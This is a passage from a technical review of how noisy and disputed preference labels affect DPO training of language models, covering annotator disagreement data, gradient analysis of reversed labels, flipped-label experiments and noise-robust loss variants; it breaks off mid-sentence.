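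The remaining rows cover AI judges and reward models. They include the top of the range, about 41% for AI labels on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. The 15–34% for AI judges on MT-Bench again matches a disagreement rate, since GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included.

Under Gao and colleagues' definition, some of the variation that DPO already assumes also counts as noise. They simulated several kinds of annotator, using a reward model as the ground truth. One kind prefers y₁ with probability σ(reward difference/γ), and its noise rate is the share of choices that go against the higher reward. At γ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, with no labelling errors. On Reddit summaries, γ = 0.9 gave a noise rate of 20% and γ = 1.25 gave 25%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, γ = 1.06 gave 30%. If the reward model's scores are on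 the right scale, an annotator who fits DPO's assumptions perfectly would have a noise rate of more than 20% on the Reddit summaries and nearly 30% on the dialogue data.

### How often people disagree

Larger human datasets show at least as much disagreement as MT-Bench. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves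 out the pairs with high disagreement, so it understates how much the annotators disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of divergent pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
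| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference and not from annotator error. The table makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. When two annotators disagree about responses of different lengths, they could want different amounts of detail, which is a difference in preference, or one of them could have mistaken length for quality, which is an error that depends on the pair.

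The labels also depend on who the annotators are. Half of MultiPref's labels come from crowd workers and half from screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, with ties counted as a separate answer. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha calls this figure a floor, because requiring agreement within each group selects the easier pairs.

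It isn't clear how much of the 9.2% reflects a real difference between experts and crowd workers, because with only two people in each group, chance can produce a similar figure. If every pair had a clear winner and each annotator erred independently 18% of the time, opposite verdicts would appear on about 9% of such pairs. When Jha used the labels to rank the six models that wrote the responses, both groups produced the same ranking, but this is less reassuring for DPO because it trains on the individual labels.

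Researchers have to ask the same people twice to distinguish unstable judgements from stable differences of opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants saw the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If random error on clear preferences were the only cause of the changed answers, the flip rate would be 20%. But the sample is small, and some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Answers of "slightly better" were much less repeatable than answers of "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" answers.

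Preference strength also helps predict other people's judgements. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether stronger preferences from some annotators of HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, predict agreement with a held-out annotator. The results support using strength as a signal, but they don't show how to convert "slightly better" into a probability.

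Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no stable preferences, particularly on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. They examined two datasets in which people gave scores instead of comparing pairs. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in particular directions. If so, it wouldn't average out over a large dataset, and a single flip rate would describe it poorly.

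### Labels from AI judges

AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while AI annotators agreed on more than 90%. The AI labels may still be no more accurate, since models with similar training can share biases.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compares AI labels with human ones on corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Three AI votes decided each label, and four people then judged 50 pairs with a unanimous AI vote and 50 with a split vote. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs with a unanimous AI vote and 38% of those with a split vote. The AI label matched that consensus on 24 of 31 pairs (77.4%) in the first group and 11 of 19 (57.9%) in the second, but the difference is uncertain with so few pairs. Even when the AI vote was unanimous, it contradicted the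 human consensus nearly a quarter of the time. Some of the mismatch had a pattern, as people favoured corrections that rewrote the sentence 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the AI judges.

An AI judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the responses. Jha had three recent open-weight models (two Qwen and one Gemma) judge MultiPref pairs in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. If a developer shows each pair once, in random order, the labels on these pairs are random. If one response is always better, a judge that reverses on 24% of pairs would then pick the worse response on about 12% of all pairs because of order alone. If the stronger model's answer always comes first, position bias instead pushes all these labels in the same direction.

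The output format had an even larger effect. Jha asked one model for its verdict once as a JSON object and once as a single token, with the prompt otherwise unchanged. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. The format change moved 146 verdicts from the first response to the second and only 3 the other way, whereas random flips would be more evenly split.

Near-ties are also common in AI-labelled data. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in several experiments in earlier sections, uses GPT-4's scores to decide which response is labelled as chosen. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of pairs. If the labels on these pairs are effectively random, a second labeller who also guessed would disagree with half of them, or about 8.5% of the dataset, even though neither labeller had made an error.

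In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to audit UltraFeedback and four other open DPO datasets. For UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO and ORPO, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. A second reward model led to broadly the same conclusions.

Some of the other 20–30% are correctly labelled pairs that the reward model got wrong. Suppose that one response is always better, that the reward model's errors are independent of the labelling errors, and that the reward model agrees with the labels on 75% of pairs. Then about 19% of the labels are wrong if the reward model is right 90% of the time, and about 8% if it is right 80% of the time. Near-ties would lower both estimates. Agreement was higher on the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features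 are easy for any judge to recognise.

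## What does a wrong label do to the gradient and to the trained policy?

A wrong label swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the loss, so training favours the worse response. It also changes the size of the gradient. In the worked example, the policy had a margin of 1 in favour of the chosen response, and the gradient weight was σ(−1) = 0.269. With the opposite label, the same four log-probabilities would give a margin of −1, a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.313, and a weight of σ(1) = 0.731. The bracketed vector in the gradient would have the same length but point in the opposite direction. The gradient would therefore be 2.7 times as large as with the correct label, and it would narrow the gap between the two responses instead of widening it.

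### Correct and reversed copies of a pair

From here on, let m be the margin in favour of the response that is really better. A copy of the pair with the correct label has a weight of σ(−m), and a copy with the reversed label has a weight of σ(m). Since σ(m) = e^m / (1 + e^m) and σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m), the ratio between them is

σ(m) / σ(−m) = e^m.

| Margin m | Weight, correct label | Weight, reversed label | Ratio e^m | Average push with 10% reversed |
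|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 | 0.169 |
| 2.20 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 | −0.082 |

*Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) criticises DPO for giving more weight to a reversed label as the policy's preference for the better response grows. This is true, but that weight can at most double during training, from 0.5 to 1. Most of the change in the ratio of a reversed label's weight to that of a correct label on the same pair comes from the correct label, whose weight falls towards zero. The ratio also exceeds 1 only if the policy has learned the right order. If the policy still prefers the worse response, with m = −1, a reversed label has only 0.37 times the weight of a correct one.

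### The average push under random flips

Suppose everyone prefers the same response (p = 1) and a random error reverses each label with probability ε. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels widen the gap with weight σ(−m), and a fraction ε narrow it with weight σ(m). The average push is

(1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε.

Random flips subtract ε from the average weight at every margin. With ε = 0.1, this removes a fifth of the weight at the start of training (0.5 becomes 0.4) but most of it at a margin of 2 (0.119 becomes 0.019). The average weight reaches zero when σ(−m) = ε, at m = log 9, or 2.20. At that margin, nine correct copies with a weight of 0.1 each balance one reversed copy with a weight of 0.9. Nine judges balanced one dissenter in the same way in the earlier example with p = 0.9, because a reversed label has the same effect on the loss whether it comes from a mistake or a minority opinion.

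When judges also disagree, the observed preference probability q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) replaces p in the earlier derivation. The average push becomes q − σ(m), and the best margin is log[q / (1 − q)]. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.74 and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

| Clean preference p | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
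| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Label flips shrink the margins of clear preferences the most, so the policy learns less about which preferences are strong. Without flips, the best margin at p = 0.99 is 11 times the best margin at p = 0.6. With ε = 0.2, this ratio falls below 6.

The effect on the policy's output can still be small. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.9, 20% random flips reduce the best log-ratio difference from 22.0 to 10.5, so the odds of the better response over the worse one grow by a factor of about 35,000 instead of 3.5 billion. A policy that started with equal probabilities for the two responses would almost never produce the worse one in either case. For this pair, raising β from 0.1 to 0.21 without any flips would reduce the best difference by the same amount.

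### When errors reverse the preference

As long as ε is below one half, random flips shrink the best margin but never change its sign. Errors that depend on the pair can change it. Qu, Li and Yuan use a more general formula,

q = (1 − ε₁)p + ε₂(1 − p),

where ε₁ is the chance of a wrong label when the judge really prefers y₁, and ε₂ the chance when the judge really prefers y₂. Both can differ from pair to pair.

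Suppose y₁ is short, y₂ is long, and 60% of judges would prefer y₁ on reflection. The judges are biased towards long answers, so those who would prefer y₁ record the wrong label 40% of the time, while those who would prefer y₂ do so only 10% of the time. The probability that y₁ is labelled as preferred is then q = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40, and the best margin changes from +0.41 to −0.41. DPO therefore learns the wrong preference even though both error rates are below one half.

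A bias of this kind also affects pairs with correct labels, because all pairs share the network's parameters. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated such a bias in a linear model, where DPO has to estimate the direction in feature space that represents the true preference. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives averages over the four flip rates.

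| Labels | Relative error | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.16 | about 9° |
| Random flips | 0.63 | about 22° |
| Flips that depend on a feature | 0.67 | about 34° |

The relative error is the distance between the estimated and true parameters, divided by the length of the true ones. It is nearly the same for both kinds of flip, but the angle is much larger when the flips depend on a feature. Under random flips, the angle of 22° accounts for a relative error of only 0.37, so the estimate probably also had the wrong length, as expected if flips shrink the margins. Random flips more than doubled the angle because the number of labels was limited, an effect that the averages above don't capture.

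### How much extra data do random flips require?

At the start of training, a flip rate of ε reduces the average signal per label to 1 − 2ε times that of a clean label, because the average signed weight on the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − ε. The random variation between labels does not shrink. Since the random error in an average over N labels is proportional to 1/√N, keeping the same ratio of signal to error takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

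| Flip rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to clean data | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound with this dependence on ε for a corrected version of the loss. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li find the same dependence for ordinary DPO, IPO and SLiC when the data are hard to separate.

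Im and Li represent each prompt by its hidden embedding and assume that the embeddings form two clusters, one for each of two possible answers. Their error rate is the fraction of new pairs to which the trained model gives a margin with the wrong sign. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate stays close to zero until the flip rate ε comes within a small distance of one half, and that distance shrinks roughly as √(log N / N). If the clusters overlap, the error rate starts to rise at lower flip rates. In both cases it approaches 50% almost linearly as ε approaches one half.

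Im and Li's theorem covers a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. They consider this realistic because developers usually stop fine-tuning early. But this is also when label errors should do the least harm in DPO. The margins are small, so reversed labels get little extra weight in the gradient, and the model has had little time to fit individual labels. The error rate also doesn't depend on the size of the margins, so it doesn't measure any harm from their shrinkage.

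Im and Li suggest that the theorem would still apply if every pair had its own flip rate, with ε set to the average, because their proof only needs to control the number of wrong labels. This seems right only if the flip rates are unrelated to the content of the pairs. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, errors that depended on a feature turned the learned direction much further than random flips at the same rates.

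### Fitting individual wrong labels

When a pair's only label is wrong, the loss on that pair is lowest at an infinite margin in favour of the worse response. The policy doesn't necessarily move towards that margin, because the same parameters are also trained on correctly labelled pairs that push in the opposite direction.

A simple model shows when the policy memorises wrong labels. Suppose each pair's margin has a part s shared by all pairs, such as a preference for accurate answers, and a private part u that belongs to that pair alone. The margin in the direction of the recorded label is u + s for a correctly labelled pair and u − s for a reversed one. Suppose also that 10% of the labels are wrong and that training has raised s to log 9 while every u is still near zero. The pushes on s from correct and reversed pairs now cancel, but those on the private parts do not. The push on u is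 0.9 for each reversed pair and 0.1 for each correct one, so the policy starts to memorise the wrong labels nine times as fast as the correct ones.

As u grows on the reversed pairs, their weights fall and they push s down less, so s can rise beyond log 9. New pairs depend only on s, so memorising wrong labels would do no harm in this model. In a language model, however, the private part also affects other pairs, because learning to prefer one bad answer changes the probabilities of words and hidden states that also occur in other answers, as in the earlier examples of entangled gradients.

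The loss also cannot avoid the problem by recognising which labels are wrong, because under the Bradley–Terry model a surprising label may record a minority preference rather than an error. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether a single label was reversed, given the true margin m and a 50% prior chance of reversal. This rate is 1/(1 + e^|m|), or 27% for a margin of 1 and 1.8% for a margin of 4.

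### When in training does the harm occur?

In the simple model, the policy learns the common pattern before it memorises exceptions. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and reversing a label does not change the length of the gradient, so a wrong label has no more influence than a correct one at first, though it has more as the margins grow. This fits the usual finding for classifiers, summarised in *ChronoSelect* (2025), that networks first learn simple patterns from the clean data and only later fit the wrong labels.

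*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order on arithmetic tasks, where networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones under each of three optimisers. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels can receive a larger training signal per example when every update uses the whole dataset. DPO's equal starting weights and small batches make this less likely, but neither paper tested DPO.

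The best direct evidence comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. They used 10,000 preference pairs to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, reversing each label with 40% probability. A sentiment classifier scored the model's reviews.

| Training steps | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% reversed | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

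The score was lowest at step 400. At 16 pairs per step, the model had seen only 6,400 pairs by then and none of them twice, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain the low score, although up to six pairs shared the same four reviews. A run of bad updates is a more likely cause. Pairs began to repeat after step 625, but the score did not fall further, so this experiment gives no sign of gradual damage from memorisation.

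*CompassDPO* (2026) compares reversed labels concentrated at the start of training with reversed labels spread throughout. The early errors did more damage to the paper's method, a modified form of DPO. But that method limits suspicious updates only after a warm-up period, so it was unprotected when the early errors occurred. The result therefore doesn't show that early errors are worse for ordinary DPO.

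### Experiments with reversed labels

In an early systematic study in 2024, Gao and colleagues trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They generated all the responses with the starting model and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, both to label the pairs and to compare the trained policy with the starting model.

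Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This pattern would be expected from the number of labels needed, which rises slowly with noise at first and then very steeply. Even with 45% noise, the trained policy beat the starting model more than half the time.

With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%. The average gradient is then zero at the start of training, so a policy trained on unlimited data would not change. The decline must therefore come from fitting the random labels of particular pairs or from random drift in the updates.

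Gao and colleagues also tried larger values of β, which did not reduce the harm and sometimes made it worse. This may be because, according to the formula for the endpoint, a larger β further reduces how far the policy moves from the reference model on every pair, which flips have already reduced, and cannot change the direction of a preference.

Liang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. They found that reversing 10% of the labels on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues greatly reduced DPO's win rate against both the chosen responses and the starting model.

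In measurements from October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs with β = 0.01, using three random seeds for each flip rate. A reward model compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
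| Win rate against DPO on the original labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Performance fell by about 4 points with each of the first two increases in the flip rate and by about 7 with the third. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.8 points, so the decline is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Some developers run DPO in several rounds, where the policy from each round generates new responses and becomes the reference model for the next. Fu and Xue (2026) did this for three rounds in *TPMM-DPO*, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and data with 10% of the labels reversed. The win rate against the starting model peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the decline to errors that pass from one reference model to the next.

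This can happen with biased labels. Each round starts from a margin of zero relative to the new reference, so a wrong preference can shift the policy again by the full log[q / (1 − q)]/β. But Fu and Xue drew new random flips in each round, and on average the labels still favour the better response. Ordinary over-optimisation explains the result equally well. The first round used human-labelled dialogues, but a reward model labelled the new pairs for the second and third rounds. A different model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged the results, so the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors in the later rounds.

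### Why do the results differ?

Findings on how well training tolerates wrong labels differ partly because they compare the trained policy with different baselines. Gao and colleagues' policy still beat its starting point with 45% noise. Luo and colleagues' policy, trained with only 30% of labels flipped, lost almost two in three comparisons to a policy trained on the original labels. Both results can hold for the same policy, because training on noisy labels can be better than no preference training and still much worse than training on good labels.

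The effect of wrong labels also depends on the data and the model. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or do not express a particular behaviour, with flip rates from 0% to 50% and ten runs at each rate. For "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two groups of statements have clearly different embeddings, accuracy stayed steady up to a higher flip rate. For "desire to remove safety precautions", where the embeddings are closer together, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. The most robust model was an instruction-tuned version, which also separated the statements best, and the least robust was a 3-billion-parameter model, which separated them least.

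The studies also differ in how noisy their data were to begin with. Gao and colleagues knew the true label of every pair by construction, whereas UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues already contain errors. If a dataset has a random flip rate a and a researcher reverses a further fraction b at random, the remaining signal is (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) of what error-free labels would give. Reversing 30% of the labels in a dataset with an existing flip rate of 25% therefore leaves a fifth of the signal, the same as a total flip rate of 40%, which is about where the curves in Gao and colleagues' experiment become steep. A point marked "0%" in one study may thus correspond to "20%" in another.

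Finally, some of the drop in performance may come from too little training rather than from learning the wrong preferences. With β = 0.01, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, a margin of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of 100, so most weights probably stayed fairly close to 0.5, where reversed labels get only slightly more weight than correct ones. At a flip rate of 30%, the average gradient is then about 40% of its clean value, and two epochs would move the policy about as far in the right direction as 0.8 epochs on clean labels. (An adaptive optimiser can offset part of this by taking larger steps.) Consistent with this, plain DPO and two losses that use a known flip rate scored 29–30% after one epoch and averaged 37–45% after two. If memorisation had been the main problem, the second epoch would probably have lowered the scores.

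### What reversed labels don't imitate

Researchers reverse labels at random so that they know which ones are wrong. These errors are spread evenly over all kinds of pairs, so they weaken preferences but do not systematically favour any kind of answer. Real judges can favour long answers or particular formats, and the policy can learn that bias as if it were a genuine preference.

Gao and colleagues tested three types of noise: random flips, a simulated annotator who errs mostly on near-ties, and a reward model with random errors in its scores. At equal noise rates, all three did similar harm, and they conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But none of their simulated annotators consistently preferred a particular style of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to biased judges.

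Random flips also affect obvious and difficult pairs equally often, whereas a careful annotator seldom gets an obvious pair wrong. Luo and colleagues simulated the reverse, with errors only on pairs whose true margin was at least 3.5, as when an annotator rushes through easy cases. With flip rates of 5% and 10%, the angle between DPO's estimate and the true direction was nearly twice as large as with correct labels (0.150 against 0.078 radians).

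Near-ties pose a different problem, because neither label is wrong. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, point out that DPO still trains the policy to separate the two responses according to the recorded label. These updates tend to cancel over many such pairs, but each pair can still teach the policy an accidental difference between two equally good answers. Reversing the label of a near-tie replaces one arbitrary label with another, so an experiment that counts the reversal as an error overstates the noise it has added.

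Evaluation can miss the harm from biased labels if the judge scoring the trained policy has the same bias as the AI judge that labelled the training data. If both favour long answers, for example, the policy will appear to improve as it learns to write longer ones. Random flips don't create this problem, because they don't follow a preference that a judge could share.

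## Can the loss be changed so that it tolerates wrong labels?

Once a policy has learned the right order for a pair, DPO gives a reversed label far more weight than a correct one, about 55 times as much at a margin of 4. Several altered losses reduce this imbalance by changing how the weight depends on the margin. Three of them require an estimate of the flip rate ε: conservative DPO (cDPO), robust DPO (rDPO) and unbiased DPO (UDPO).

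A loss can use only the recorded label, so from here on m is again the margin in favour of the response labelled as chosen. When the policy has learned the true preference, a wrongly labelled pair has a negative margin. The table gives the weights for ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Gradient weight | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| cDPO | σ(−m) − ε | 0.782 | 0.3 | −0.182 |
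| rDPO | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.315 | 0.833 | 0.351 |
| UDPO | σ(m − log a) − σ(m), with a = ε/(1 − ε) | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.013 |

At m = 0, where every pair starts, the gradients of the four losses differ only by a constant factor. Their first updates therefore point in the same direction, and an adaptive optimiser makes them nearly the same size. Any benefit from changing the loss has to come later, when the margins have spread out.

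### Smoothing the labels

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in 2023. It applies label smoothing, an older technique from classification, and treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

On a pair with a single label, the weight is zero at m = log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and negative for larger m. The cDPO loss therefore has a minimum at a finite m, unlike the DPO loss, and this limits how far the policy can go in memorising any one label.

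Label smoothing in cDPO doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. Adding the opposite label with weight ε = 0.2 has the same average effect as reversing another 20% of the labels at random. Suppose everyone prefers y₁ and 20% of the labels are already wrong. These flips limit DPO's best margin to log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. cDPO shrinks it further to log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, as if 32% of the labels were wrong.

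### Subtracting the expected error

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues change the sign of the second term and rescale the result:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is rDPO. Its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. To see why, write A for the DPO loss with the correct label and B for the DPO loss with the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and rDPO's loss is [(1 − ε)A − εB]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is wrong, and the loss is [(1 − ε)B − εA]/(1 − 2ε). In the average, the B terms cancel and A has the coefficient

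[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1.

A loss with this property is unbiased. The proof holds at every margin and for any network, but it requires ε to be the true flip rate and to be the same for all pairs.

What happens on a single pair is less reassuring. Since B = A + m when the label is correct, rDPO's loss can also be written as

−log σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · m.

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss, which levels off at zero. The second is a bonus that grows with the margin without limit, so the loss has no lower bound. Its weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), and at ε = 0.4 it lies between 2 and 3 at every margin. This is nearly constant, much like the weight in the "unlikelihood" baseline, whose summaries degenerated into repetition.

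The bonus is harmless on average because reversed labels on similar pairs push the model the other way. But most datasets have one label per pair, and a large network can often separate similar pairs, so it can lower the loss without limit by fitting each label.

The correction also makes the loss noisier. The variance formula in the paper implies a standard deviation of m√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε) across random label flips. At m = 2 and ε = 0.4 this is 4.9, while the clean loss that rDPO estimates is 0.127. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance is bounded when the margins are bounded, but their bound applies to the loss before it is divided by 1 − 2ε.

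### A biased loss with the right minimum

Suppose the policy's implicit rewards are correct and a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random. The probability of the recorded label is then (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the usual statistical method would minimise

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues consider this loss first and reject it, along with cDPO, because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. Two years later, Wang and colleagues proposed UDPO, whose loss is

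−log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

The two papers use the same loss. Since σ(m) = e^m/(e^m + 1) and σ(−m) = 1/(e^m + 1), the probability of the recorded label equals (1 − ε)(e^m + a)/(e^m + 1). The factor 1 − ε adds only a constant to the loss, so it doesn't affect training. One paper calls the loss biased and the other calls it unbiased.

Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different properties of the loss. The average UDPO loss does not match the clean loss at every margin, so UDPO is biased in the sense that rDPO isn't. But if the clean preference probability is p, the average UDPO loss on a pair is still lowest when σ(m) = p, as it is for DPO on clean labels.

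For training, the position of the minimum matters more than the value of the loss. An unbiased loss is still useful because, when the network cannot give every pair its ideal margin, different losses may have different minima. In that case, rDPO has the same minimum as DPO trained on clean labels, at least with unlimited data, while UDPO may not.

UDPO's weight is the cDPO weight, (1 − ε) − σ(m), with the fixed 1 − ε replaced by σ(m − log a), the probability that the recorded label is correct given the policy's current margin and the flip rate. For ε = 0.2, this probability is 0.07 at m = −4, 0.8 at m = 0 and 0.995 at m = 4. When the margin is large and negative, the label is probably wrong by this estimate, and UDPO gives it almost no weight.

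On any given pair, rDPO and UDPO have the same ratio between the weight of a reversed label and that of a correct one. The ratio approaches (1 − ε)/ε as the margin grows, so it never exceeds 4 for ε = 0.2, while DPO's grows without limit. However, rDPO continues to give weight to pairs with large margins in either direction, while UDPO gives them little. A wrong label can therefore add at most −log a, or 1.39, to UDPO's loss, but there is no limit to what it can add to rDPO's.

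### Is it safe to overestimate the flip rate?

Developers rarely know ε. Wang and colleagues claim that this matters little for UDPO, because the loss still has the right optimum if the assumed ε is too high. They prove this under the assumption that everyone prefers the same response (p = 1). The right margin is then infinite, and they show that overestimating ε also gives an infinite margin.

With graded preferences the claim fails. If q is the observed preference probability and ε̂ the assumed flip rate, the optimum of both rDPO and UDPO satisfies

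σ(m) = (q − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂).

For p = 0.9 with no flips, the right margin is 2.20. But with ε̂ = 0.2, the formula gives σ(m) = 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17, which no margin can achieve, so the optimum is infinite. Wang and colleagues' proof of another theorem also implies that UDPO has a finite optimum only if q lies between ε̂ and 1 − ε̂.

The next table shows the best margin for a pair with p = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.2, so q = 0.74. The right margin is again 2.20.

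| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO and UDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | no limit |

Overestimating the flip rate still gives the right winner, but it removes the difference between a clear preference and a narrow one. Wang and colleagues suggest a default of a = 0.8 for a rescaled version, α-UDPO. This assumes a flip rate of 44%, so the best margin is infinite for any response that wins more than 56% of the labels. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to find the majority's choice, but not if the policy should still produce both answers when the labels split 60/40.

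Such overestimates are likely because many published noise rates are disagreement rates. Suppose a quarter of judges prefer y₂ and nobody makes a mistake. A developer who treats the minority's labels as errors would set ε̂ = 0.25, and the corrected loss would then push the margin towards infinity.

### Symmetric losses

Another group of losses needs no flip rate at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses ℓ for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K. Under random flips, the average loss on a pair with margin m is

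(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

If a loss's values at m and −m always add up to the same constant, flipping labels at a rate ε below one half only multiplies the average clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant. The policy with the lowest average loss therefore stays the same, whatever the network. Three such losses are the sigmoid loss, σ(−m); the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between m = −1 and m = 1 and is flat elsewhere; and the unhinged loss, 1 − m. The unhinged loss gives every pair the same weight, so it has the same problems as unweighted training.

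The sigmoid loss has the weight σ(m)σ(−m), which is largest at m = 0 and shrinks equally in both directions. A correct label and a reversed label on the same pair therefore have the same weight. However, the loss discards the strength of a preference, because the average loss for a pair is lowest at an infinite margin whether p = 0.6 or p = 0.99.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering every possible pair, a policy that minimises such a loss ranks all responses correctly and has a higher average reward than the reference model. Under the same assumptions, ordinary DPO also ranks responses correctly despite random flips, because they shrink its margins without changing their signs. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer a symmetric loss to DPO. The identity above is a better argument for a symmetric loss, because it also applies when the network can't fit every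 pair.

Their framework also allows for annotators who err more often in one direction, and they give the example of someone who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. That example violates their assumption that both error rates are below one half, because such an annotator mislabels every pair on which GPT-3.5 did better. Changing the loss can't recover a preference that appears in none of the labels.

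### ROPO and Dr. DPO

In *ROPO*, a revised version of their paper on noise tolerance, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss gets α times as much weight, with α = 14 in the main experiments. Only the sigmoid loss is symmetric, but they keep some of the DPO loss because it leads to less extreme preference probabilities, which they suggest could help keep language models from discriminating against minorities. The full method also removes suspicious pairs and generates new ones.

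Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, compares the pairs within a batch. Junkang Wu and colleagues, who proposed it, replace the average DPO loss of a batch with

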